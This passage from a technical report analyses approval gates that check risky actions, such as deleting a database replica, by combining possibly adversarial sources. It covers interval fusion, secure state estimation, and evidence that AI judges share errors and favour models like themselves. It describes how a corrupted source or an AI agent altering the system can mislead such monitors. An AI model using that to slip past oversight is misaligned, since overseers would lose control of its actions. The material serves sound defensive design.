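The method depends on honest intervals containing the true value at the moment of decision, and an old interval may no longer contain it. Marzullo therefore widens each old interval by the most that the quantity could have changed since the measurement. A replica that stops updating falls behind by one second every second, so a lag of [0,1] seconds measured a minute ago becomes [0,61] seconds now. If the timestamp is genuine, a stale reading then leads to a block instead of a false approval. Ivanov and colleagues also use earlier readings to narrow the current fused interval, and prove that this never widens it.

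Sources can also fail briefly and recover. Marzullo points out that a combiner might happen to read each source just when it is wrong. The combiner should therefore collect all its readings within a period in which at most k different sources fail.

Dropping silent sources is as risky here as in a vote. When Marzullo's combiner drops one, it reduces both N and k by one, which is correct only if the missing source was one of the k faulty ones. Suppose the true lag is 4.8 seconds and the limit is 4.5. An attacker cuts off the honest instrument that would have reported [4,7]. The adversarial source reports [1,4], and the remaining two report [2,5] and [3,6]. If the combiner reduces N to 3 and k to 0, the fused interval is [3,4], the overlap of all three reports, and the gate wrongly approves the deletion. If k stays at 1, the fused interval is [2,5], which contains the true lag, and the gate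 blocks the deletion.

Many real error ranges are confidence intervals, which usually, but not always, contain the true value. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (2024) and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describe combining them by keeping the values that more than half of the intervals contain. The result misses the true value at most twice as often as the individual intervals do, even if their errors are correlated in an unknown way. If each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, then on average 5% of the intervals miss, so half or more of them can miss at most 10% of the time.

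A 10% chance of error is far too high for deleting a production database. If each interval misses once in a thousand cases, the limit on that chance falls to 0.2%. But this calculation assumes that no source is adversarial. In a gate that has to tolerate k wrong reports, each miss by an honest source counts as one of the k.

### The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm

Some systems need a single number, for example to set the speed of a motor. The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm, from 1996, outputs both Marzullo's interval and a single estimate. It splits the reported values into regions according to how many intervals contain them, and drops every region that fewer than N − k intervals contain. It then averages the midpoints of the remaining regions, weighting each by the number of intervals that contain the region.

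When the fourth source reports [8,11], the only region left is [4,5], so the estimate is 4.5 seconds. When it reports [5,8], the regions [4,5] and [5,6] remain, each with a weight of 3, and the estimate is 5. (All four intervals contain the value 5 itself, but counting it as a separate region doesn't change the average.)

In the three-source example, the region [2,4] has weight 2, [4,5] has weight 3 and [5,7] has weight 2. The estimate is (2 × 3 + 3 × 4.5 + 2 × 6) / 7 = 4.5 seconds. This is the middle of the range on which the two honest reports agree, even though the fused interval spans [2,7].

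However, the estimate can't justify approval. If the true lag were 4.9 seconds and the limit 4.8, an estimate of 4.5 would lead to a false approval. The interval [2,7] would lead to a block because it extends above the limit.

Ao and colleagues studied how far the results of combiners running the same algorithm can differ when adversarial sources send them different reports. Suppose the two copies of the gate, East and West, both receive [2,5], [3,6] and [4,7] from the honest instruments. The adversarial source sends [5,8] to East and [1,4] to West, so East's fused interval is [4,6] and West's is [3,5]. With a limit of 5.5 seconds, East blocks the deletion and West approves it. West's approval is still correct, because its interval contains the true lag and lies entirely below the limit. If the copies must reach the same decision, they first have to agree on what each source reported, using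 the methods from the previous section.

For Marzullo's method, Ao and colleagues show that all the fused intervals lie within the range of values that at least N − 2k honest reports support. In this example that range is [3,6], so the top of one copy's interval can be at most 3 seconds above the bottom of the other's, and here it is exactly 3 seconds above.

For the Brooks–Iyengar estimate, the bound is the width of the same range divided by 1 + α, where α = (N − k) / ((2N − k)k). With four sources and k = 1, α is 3/7, so two estimates can differ by at most 2.1 seconds. In the example, the estimates are 5 and 4. The advantage over Marzullo's bound shrinks as the system grows: the Brooks–Iyengar bound is 70% of Marzullo's for four sources and k = 1, but 88% for ten sources and k = 3. In the worst case, the adversarial sources stagger the ends of their intervals to create many thin regions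 near one end of the range. Each thin region counts as much in the average as a broad one with the same number of reports.

### When a small change in one report moves the result

Marzullo's fused interval can jump when one report changes slightly. Suppose the fourth source reports [6.01,9.01]. This doesn't overlap [3,6], so the fused interval is [4,5]. If the report shifts to [5.99,8.99], the values from 5.99 to 6 lie within three reported intervals, and the fused interval becomes [4,6]. A shift of 0.02 seconds has moved the upper end by one second, which changes the gate's decision if the limit is 5.5 seconds. Rushby warns that such a jump in a control system could jolt the machinery.

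Schmid and Schossmaier found a method whose interval doesn't jump. Its lower end is the (k + 1)-th largest of the reported lower ends, and its upper end is the (k + 1)-th smallest of the reported upper ends. This interval also contains the true value. At least one of the k + 1 smallest upper ends comes from a correct report, so it is no lower than the true value. The (k + 1)-th smallest is the highest of these, so it is no lower than the true value either. The same reasoning works for the lower end.

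They prove that if each end of every reported interval moves by less than some amount δ, each end of the resulting interval also moves by less than δ. This is called a Lipschitz condition. They also prove that no other method that meets this condition and always gives an interval containing the true value can give a narrower one.

The table compares the three methods, with k = 1 throughout. In the first four rows, the honest reports are [2,5], [3,6] and [4,7]. In the last row, they are [2,5] and [4,7].

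| Adversarial report | Marzullo | Brooks–Iyengar estimate | Schmid and Schossmaier |
|---|---|---|---|
| [8,11] | [4,5] | 4.5 | [4,6] |
| [6.01,9.01] | [4,5] | 4.5 | [4,6] |
| [5.99,8.99] | [4,6] | about 5.2 | [4,6] |
| [5,8] | [4,6] | 5 | [4,6] |
| [2,7], with three sources | [2,7] | 4.5 | [2,7] |

The Brooks–Iyengar estimate also jumps, from 4.5 to about 5.2. Schmid and Schossmaier's interval stays the same, but it is wider than Marzullo's when the adversarial report is obviously wrong. They recommend discarding such reports first, but this makes the result jump again, because the combiner would discard [6.01,9.01] and keep [5.99,8.99].

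For a gate with a single upper limit, their method is equivalent to a vote in which each source approves if its own interval lies entirely below the limit, and k + 1 approvals are required. This is because the (k + 1)-th smallest upper end is below the limit exactly when at least k + 1 reports lie entirely below it. Schmid and Schossmaier show that Marzullo's interval is the same as theirs unless some report fails to overlap it. With one limit, then, Marzullo's method improves on a vote only when a report is identifiably wrong. In the first row of the table, only [2,5] lies entirely below 5.5 seconds, so a vote that needs two approvals would block the deletion. Marzullo's method approves it because [8,11] must be wrong, which means that the other three reports are right.

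Measurements help more when a value must stay between two limits. One set of sources can then rule out values that are too low while another rules out values that are too high, even if no single report lies entirely within the limits.

Rushby generally prefers Schmid and Schossmaier's method. That makes sense for a controller that adjusts a machine continuously, or for copies of a gate that read the same instruments at slightly different times. For a single approval decision, Marzullo's method looks better. Both methods produce an interval that contains the true value, but Marzullo's is narrower and so causes fewer false blocks.

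### The best estimate when faults are random

The methods so far make no assumptions about how likely different errors are. Temprana Alonso, Shirani and Iyengar (2022), in *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks*, ask what a designer could achieve by knowing those probabilities. They want each combiner's estimate to be close to both the true value and the other combiners' estimates, and they show that these goals conflict. Each combiner is most accurate when it outputs the expected value given the reports it has received, but the combiners agree best when they all ignore the sensors and output the same constant.

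Finding the best compromise requires the full probability distribution and a lot of computation, so they propose a more practical family of methods based on the Brooks–Iyengar algorithm. For every possible choice of k faulty sources, the combiner finds the values that all the remaining intervals contain and takes their midpoint. It then calculates a weighted average of these midpoints.

One version is provably the most accurate possible when the true value is equally likely to be anywhere in a known range and the honest intervals follow a simple random pattern. It weights the midpoint of each shared range by the range's length divided by the product of the widths of the intervals that share it. With [2,5], [3,6], [4,7] and [5,8], leaving out [5,8] gives a shared range of [4,5], and leaving out [2,5] gives [5,6]. Leaving out either of the other two gives only the point 5, which has zero length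 and so zero weight. The midpoints 4.5 and 5.5 have equal weight, so the estimate is 5 seconds.

Temprana Alonso and colleagues simulated ten sensors, one to seven of them faulty, reporting to two combiners. The optimal version had the smallest average squared error. The Marzullo and Brooks–Iyengar methods also did well when no more than a third of the sensors were faulty. All three were more accurate than the best fixed weighted sum of the interval endpoints.

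These results don't carry over to adversarial sources. In the simulation, faulty sensors reported random intervals unrelated to the true value or to one another, whereas an adversarial source may know the true lag and choose [5,8] to do the most damage. Squared error also penalizes an estimate that is a second too high as much as one that is a second too low, but for the replica gate only the low estimate can lead to a false approval.

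## What changes when the sources observe different things?

The counts so far assume that every honest source can judge the whole question, but in the replica gate some can't. The safety rule covers both queries and lag, and the network-flow log contains nothing about lag. Suppose only the monitoring service and the database engine measure lag, so only the metric and the transaction status reflect it. The model reviewer and the human read the request but take no measurements of their own.

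If the lag is 40 seconds and no queries are running, the metric and the transaction status count against deletion. The other three sources show no problem, so they count in favor. The gate approves the deletion three to two, even though every source reported accurately and the gate was supposed to tolerate two false reports.

A better combiner decides each fact separately and counts only the sources that observe it. The table shows this for three facts, the last of which is new to the example.

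| What would make deletion unsafe | Sources that observe it | Adversarial sources tolerated | Tolerated if the gate only has to prevent false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running queries | Metric, flow log, transaction status | 1 | 2 |
| Too much lag | Metric, transaction status | 0 | 1 |
| Another team still needs the replica | Human | 0 | 0 |

If the metric reports a lag of 2 seconds and the database engine reports 40, the other three sources can't show which is right. The combiner can block whenever the two disagree, but either one can then stop every deletion by disagreeing with the other. Adding a sixth source that only observes queries wouldn't help.

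Counting the observers for each fact separately is a safe rule. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) shows that a majority vote recovers any part of a system's state that at least 2k + 1 sensors can each determine alone. But the rule can require more sources than necessary, because a source that reports a mixture of several facts helps to check all of them.

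### Removing any 2k sources

Engineers who protect vehicles and power grids against false sensor data call this problem secure state estimation. The state is the list of values they want to know. A set of sensors makes the state observable if no two states would produce the same honest reports from that set. The reports may include several readings over time. For example, it takes two readings of a car's position to reveal its speed.

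Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a system s-sparse observable if its state remains observable after any s sensors are removed. They prove that the state can be recovered despite k corrupted sensors if and only if the system is 2k-sparse observable. They assume noiseless readings and an attacker who controls the same sensors throughout.

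The condition is necessary for the same reason as in the argument about Monday and Tuesday, except that the two days now also look alike to some extra honest sources. If the condition fails, some pair of states, A and B, look the same to all but 2k sources. In state A, the attacker can make half of the 2k sources report what they would in B. In state B, the attacker can make the other half report what they would in A. The combiner receives the same reports in both cases.

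The condition is also sufficient. Suppose two states could each explain the reports with at most k lies. At most 2k sources lie under at least one of these explanations. The rest are honest under both, so both states must produce the same reports from them. Those remaining sources determine the state, so the two states must be the same. The combiner can therefore look for a state that contradicts at most k reports, and it will find only the true one.

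When every source observes the same single fact, any one of them is enough to determine it. The condition then requires only that at least one source remain after any 2k are removed, which gives the familiar bound N ≥ 2k + 1. When each source observes only part of the state, at least 2k + 1 sources are still necessary, and more may be needed.

The proof doesn't depend on linear equations, and *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2015) extends the result to nonlinear systems. The combiner does need to know what each honest source would report in each state.

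### Two unknowns and four sources

Let x be the number of log records that the main database has written and y the number that the replica has applied, so the replica lags by x − y records. If each source reports only x or only y, tolerating one adversarial source takes six sources, three for each value. With five, one value would have at most two sources, and removing those would leave no source that reports it.

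Four sources are enough if they report x, y, x + y and x − y. The sum might come from a storage meter that covers both machines, and the difference from a lag monitor that takes its own measurements. Any two of these reports determine both x and y, so the state remains observable after any two sources are removed.

Suppose that x is really 100 and y is really 60, but the source for y reports 98 to hide the lag. The combiner receives 100, 98, 160 and 40. It can take each pair of reports as true and check what that implies for the other two:

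| Reports taken as true | x | y | Reports that must then be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and x + y | 100 | 60 | y |
| x and x − y | 100 | 60 | y |
| x + y and x − y | 100 | 60 | y |
| x and y | 100 | 98 | x + y, x − y |
| y and x + y | 62 | 98 | x, x − y |
| y and x − y | 138 | 98 | x, x + y |

Only the true values, 100 and 60, explain the reports with a single lie.

The saving grows with the number of unknowns. With n unknowns and k adversarial sources, direct reports require n(2k + 1) sources. If each source instead reports one well-chosen combination of the unknowns, n + 2k sources are enough, because n reports must remain after removing 2k to determine the n unknowns. With five unknowns and two adversarial sources, that is 9 sources instead of 25.

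### The link to error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code adds redundant symbols to a message so that a receiver can repair a few damaged ones. The number it can repair depends on the code's minimum distance, the smallest number of positions in which two valid strings differ. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) treats the state as the message and each sensor's readings as one symbol.

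If the state remains observable after removing any θ sensors, but not always after removing θ + 1, the minimum distance is θ + 1. A gate can then correct k corrupted sensors when 2k ≤ θ, and detect that something is wrong when k ≤ θ. In the example with x and y, θ is 2, so the gate can correct one false report and detect two. A gate that blocks whenever the four reports are inconsistent would therefore never accept false values when at most two sources are adversarial.

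Mishra and colleagues also give an example with five sensors, any two of which are enough to determine the state. Sensor 1 would report the same value in two possible states. Sensors 2 and 3 report values that fit one of those states, sensors 4 and 5 report values that fit the other, and either pair could be adversarial. A gate with five sources can tolerate two adversarial ones only if each source is enough to determine the answer on its own.

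### Noise

When readings are noisy, the honest reports no longer fit any state exactly, and an adversarial source can make a false report look like noise. Suppose each honest report in the example may be off by up to 1. The true values are again x = 100 and y = 60, and the honest sources report x = 99, y = 60 and x + y = 161. The source for x − y is adversarial and reports 34 instead of 40.

The combiner now has two explanations that each require only one false report. If the report of x − y is false, the lag is between 38 and 40 records. If the report of y is false, the lag is 34 or 35. With a limit of 36 records, the gate should block the action, because one surviving explanation is unsafe. This applies the rule for fused intervals to a whole set of explanations. A combiner that picked one explanation could be wrong by 6 records, even though every honest instrument is accurate to within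 1.

Some combinations magnify noise far more. Reports of x and x + 0.01y determine y in principle, but an error of 0.1 in either report shifts the estimate of y by 10. Shoukry and Tabuada therefore supplement the yes-or-no condition with a number, the restricted eigenvalue, that measures how far a system is from failing it.

Mishra and colleagues assume that the noise follows a bell curve of known width and that the attacker can't predict it. For each group of N − k sensors, their method computes an estimate from the group's readings and checks over a long period whether the readings stray from it by more than noise would explain. It uses the estimate from the first group that passes. That group may include corrupted sensors, but only if their false readings do little damage to the estimate. With high probability, the average squared error is at most slightly above what the least informative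 group of N − k sensors would give if none were corrupted. No method can guarantee better, because the attacker could make the k most useful sensors report only zeros.

That guarantee works well for steering a vehicle, but it is weaker for a gate, because the average error over a long period can stay small even if the estimate is badly wrong at the moment of deletion.

### The cost of finding the corrupted sources

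Mao and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of corrupted sensors that explains the readings is NP-hard, even if the state never changes, so no method can be fast in every case unless P = NP. Checking whether a design is 2k-sparse observable is coNP-complete, so as far as anyone knows, that is also intractable for large systems.

A small gate can try every possible group of k suspects. With five sources and k = 2, there are ten pairs. With 15 sensors and k = 5, there are 3,003 groups, and Mishra and colleagues found that a search that looks for small sets of reports that can't all be true was about ten times as fast as trying every group. In the noiseless example, three sets of reports conflict: x, y and x + y; x, y and x − y; and y, x + y and x − y. Each set contains at least one false report. If only one report is false, it must be y, the only one in all three sets.

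Mao and colleagues also identify a large class of easy cases. If each part of the state changes over time in its own way, a sensor that reports a mixture of the parts can separate them by taking several readings. A majority vote on each part then recovers the state whenever recovery is possible.

### Approximate redundancy

Real sources are rarely perfectly redundant. In *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) analyze the case where removing sources changes the answer slightly. Their f is the number of adversarial sources, which this report calls k. Each source supplies a cost function, which can express how badly each possible value fits what that source observed. A group's answer is the value with the lowest total cost across its sources.

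The sources have (2f, ε)-redundancy if, for every group of N − k sources, removing up to k more moves the group's answer by at most ε. When ε is zero and the observations are linear, this is the same as 2k-sparse observability. Liu and colleagues prove two results about how close a combiner can get to the answer of any N − k honest sources:

- No deterministic method can guarantee an error of at most ε unless the sources have (2f, ε)-redundancy.
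- If they do have it, a method exists whose error is at most 2ε.

The method computes an answer from every group of N − k sources, measures how far each answer moves when k more sources are removed, and outputs the answer that moves least. The answer from a group of honest sources moves by at most ε, so the chosen answer does too. The chosen group and the honest group share at least N − 2k honest sources, and the answer from those shared sources is within ε of both groups' answers. The chosen answer is therefore at most 2ε from the honest group's answer.

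Suppose three honest instruments report lags of 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4 seconds, and a group's answer is its average. The honest group's answer is 4.2, and removing any one instrument changes it by at most 0.1, so ε is 0.1. If the adversarial source reports 9, every group that includes it is unstable, and the method outputs 4.2. If it reports 3.82 instead, the group 3.82, 4.0 and 4.2 is slightly more stable than the honest one, and the method outputs 4.01, which is 0.19 too low. A gate that uses this method should therefore approve only if the estimate is at least 2ε below the limit.

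This guarantee is relative to the honest sources' answer, which may be wrong if those sources share a bias. Liu and colleagues also call the method impractical for large systems because of the number of groups. They analyze faster methods for smooth cost functions, but one requires fewer than a third of the sources to be adversarial, even in the best case.

*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (Liu, 2025) proves that, with k-sparse observability, the true state is on a list of candidates, one for each possible set of corrupted sensors. Liu argues that this weaker requirement can replace the 2k condition, even if more than half of the sensors are corrupted, but concedes that the true state can't be identified if it appears on the list only once. A gate could still use the list, since it can safely approve an action if every candidate is safe. An adversarial source can block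 approval by adding an unsafe candidate, so the list protects only against false approvals.

### Logs, tests and reviewers

A gate only has to determine whether the action is safe, which doesn't require recovering the whole state. The same proof shows that the gate can always decide correctly if and only if every safe situation differs from every unsafe one in the honest reports of at least 2k + 1 sources. If the gate only has to prevent false approvals, a difference in k + 1 sources is enough. Designers can check this by listing the ways an action could be unsafe and counting the sources whose reports would change in each case.

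If the replica lags too far behind the main database, only two reports change. A test could provide a third by writing a marker to the main database and timing how long it takes to reach the replica. But a test counts only toward the problems it can detect, so one that passes whether or not queries are running doesn't add to the number of reports that would reveal running queries.

Reviewers fit the theory poorly, because no known rule connects the state to what an honest reviewer will report. Two honest reviewers may disagree about the same request, so a conflict between a reviewer and a log doesn't prove that either is adversarial. *A New Approach for Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Extensions to Byzantine-Resilience* (Mitra, Richards and Sundaram, 2019) replaces the fixed rule with probabilities. Each participant knows how likely each of its observations would be under each hypothesis,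 and discards the k highest and k lowest beliefs it receives from others. But the participants become certain only by making many fresh observations, and a reviewer that reads the same ticket again may just repeat its mistake.

Without equations, a gate also can't use x + y and x − y to reduce the number of observers, so each fact needs its own 2k + 1. Designers can sometimes find equations in existing systems. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) did this for the software that routes traffic across a large cloud provider's network. Incorrect inputs to that software had caused more than a third of the major outages over five years. In one case, its map of the network was missing about a third of the available capacity, but the existing checks accepted the map because no region was completely empty.

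CrossCheck compares such inputs with the routers' own traffic counters. The counters at the two ends of a link should match, because bytes that leave one end should arrive at the other. A few inconsistent counters suggest a faulty router, while inconsistencies all along a path suggest a wrong input. During four weeks of monitoring a live network, CrossCheck caught the only known incorrect input and raised no false alarms. In simulations, it raised none even with 30% of the router data missing or corrupted. These faults were bugs and noise, whereas an attacker who controls the routers at both ends of a link could change both counters to match.

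A similar check for the replica could compare the connections that application servers have opened with those the replica has accepted. This would link logs from different machines and might protect the gate better than adding another reviewer.

An AI agent may also change the system while the gate is assessing it. In *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks*, Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues (2019) consider an attacker who can alter up to r of the system's control inputs and k of its sensors. The state can then be recovered if and only if, after any 2k sensors are removed, the remaining sensors still determine it even when any 2r of the inputs are unknown. A gate that infers the state partly from a record of the agent's commands therefore needs extra redundancy in case the record omits some commands.

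## How independent are the errors of AI judges and other redundant sources?

Designers often justify a small k by pointing out that different people or companies built the sources. This argument holds only if separately built sources make mistakes independently. Researchers first tested this assumption on ordinary computer programs.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and uses the majority output. By 1986, an Airbus airliner and the Swedish railways were using pairs of separately written programs. That year, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson) tested whether such programs fail independently.

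Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared its outputs with those of a program they had tested heavily.

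The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of inputs. To work out how often failures should coincide, Knight and Leveson gave each version i its observed failure rate pᵢ. If failures are independent, the chance that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

Suppose the versions fail independently, where pᵢ is the chance that version i fails on a given input and P₀ is the chance that none fails. The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum of P₀pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) over all versions, so the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over a million inputs, this formula predicts that two or more versions will fail together about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 such failures, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction.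 On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but several programmers checked for only one of these angles. Programs from both universities shared faults, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

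The same mistake doesn't always cause failures on the same inputs, though. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The mistake caused 71 to 206 failures per program, but the failures coincided on only eight inputs.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The experiment had tested one problem, and their original conclusion was only that voting may be less reliable than it would be if errors were independent, which doesn't make it useless.

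Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. The agents wrote 69 programs, using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the acceptance test. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 115 coincident failures, but there were 429. The main cause was a geometric mistake shared by many programs, which used the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them. Programs in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

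Voting still helped, because it removes mistakes that only one member of a group makes. The average program failed on 387 inputs, while the average group of three failed on 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and without it the average program would have failed on about 173 inputs. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, about as many as a typical faulty program did alone.

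### Nine judges worth about two

Companies now use panels of language models to judge the output of other models, on the theory that models from different developers make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this theory with nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

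The judges were wrong on about 32% of the pairs they judged, on average. If their errors were independent, any two judges would both be wrong on about 11%. Kohli measured the overlap in errors using a correlation coefficient, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for judges that are always wrong on the same items. The coefficient averaged 0.391 across all pairs of judges. At that correlation, two typical judges are both wrong on about 19% of items.

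The Kish formula, which comes from survey statistics, turns this correlation into an effective number of sources. Suppose there are N sources, the error of each has variance σ², and every two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average combines N variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

The average of n independent sources would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

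n = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391 provide 9 / 4.13, or 2.18, effective sources. Adding more judges hardly helps, because at this correlation the effective number can never exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Five of the judges already provide 1.96 on average.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, against 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli then simulated nine independent judges that made each kind of mistake as often as the real ones did on items of similar difficulty, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. Differences in difficulty, which can lead judges to err on the same items, accounted for only 7% of the gap between the real and simulated panels, or 13.5% when Kohli used ten levels of difficulty instead of three. Difficulty may explain more of the gap than this, since Kohli measured it by how much people disagreed,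 and an item could be hard for models without being hard for people.

Unanimous answers were also less reliable than they would be if the judges erred independently. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Kohli estimates that independent judges would be wrong in only about 0.02% of such cases. Including pairs where their wrong answers differed, all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

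The main caveat is that people often disagree about these sentence pairs. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of the pairs on which annotators disagreed most. Some of those "errors" may be reasonable minority readings that the judges share.

Kohli's other results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 sources. Kohli also tested the judges on RewardBench, where they pick the better of two responses and each item has a fixed correct answer. There the panel was worth only 1.99 sources, and it was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge.

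Human annotators were more independent than the models. Across three sets of sentence pairs, ten human labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, while the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. The Kish formula puts the correlation at about 0.08 to 0.16 between people and 0.33 to 0.39 between models. But Kohli drew the ten labels at random from the pooled annotations rather than following the same ten people throughout. The annotators were also strangers working separately, and colleagues who read the same summary before approving a deletion could make much more correlated errors.

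### What makes models err alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Even models with independent errors would agree more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

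Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger. A shared base architecture added almost 8 points on the larger one. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when their developers and architectures differed. According to Kim and colleagues' regression for the smaller leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different developers agree on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, and on about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average.

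This measure does not capture how often two reviewers are both wrong, which is what the designer of a gate that only approves or blocks most needs to know. At such a gate, each action has only one wrong verdict, so two reviewers that are both wrong always agree.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA that covers right and wrong answers together:

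κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer, based on the probabilities they assign to each option. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two reviewers are each right about 90% of actions. If they were independent, they would agree on 82%, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

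Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. The more accurate the models, the more similar their answers were by this measure. Better reviewers can still make a gate safer, even when their errors are more correlated. Two reviewers that are each wrong 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3, are both wrong about 9% of the time. If each reviewer's error rate falls to 5% while the correlation doubles to 0.6, they are both wrong about 3% of the time. A designer who assumed independence would have expected 0.25%.

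A reviewer can also make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers from 39 others without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' actual accuracy. Kim and colleagues found a likely reason: when a judge and a model have the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as correct. Adding more reviewers to an approval gate gives little protection against a misunderstanding that they share with the agent.

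Later work increasingly suggests that choosing judges from different model families is not enough to make their errors independent. In Kohli's panel, the mean error correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different families. Changing the wording of the prompt or the randomness of the answers made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean correlation to 0.456.

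Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Models of similar ability tended to give the same answers, even when different companies had made them. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Some of the hardest questions were about a government resolution that was missing from the prompt, and using different models would not have fixed the shared failures this caused.

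AI judges of quite different kinds can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, with three ordinary language models that explain their verdicts. It used 5,003 judgments from seven benchmarks. On the 84 wrong answers in which one decision model, Jev, was most confident, the language models repeated the error in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

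As in Kohli's study, disagreement among people complicates the result. Where Rao and Callison-Burch had several human ratings per item, the raters were split on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The result is still discouraging for a gate that consults a second reviewer only when the first is unsure, because the errors most likely to be shared were the confident ones, which the gate would never refer. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated such gates with their basic set of language models, accuracy was at most 2.7 points above that of the best single judge.

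Perhaps designers could find out in advance which models are likely to fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from ordinary text. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how well a compression program could shrink two responses together. If C(x) is the compressed length of response x, and xy is the two responses joined, the distance between them is

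[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

When two responses share many patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one, so the distance is small. Tieman and Markou then shuffled each response to estimate how much of the distance comes only from using the same characters, and removed that part.

On all ten benchmarks, models that were further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers, after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.216. The most distant pairs of models still shared more failures than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the closest pairs. The result depends on the shuffling step, since greater raw distance went with slightly more shared failure. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether a panel of distant models performs better. For now, the method looks more useful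 for choosing which reviewers to test than for deciding which to trust.

### Whether a panel is still worth having

In Kohli's comparison, panels gain almost nothing over the best single judge, but they do beat the average judge. The nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, and the panel was right 72.0% of the time, a gain of 4.5 points. On Colombian law, the majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the average model and 90.5% for the best. Kohli notes that an earlier proposal by Verga and colleagues, which favored panels of small models, also compared panels with the average judge.

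The average judge may be the fairer comparison, because a designer without labeled test cases doesn't know which judge is best. The best judge also varies by task. In Kohli's tests, Qwen3-32B was best on the main set of sentence pairs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on another set and on RewardBench.

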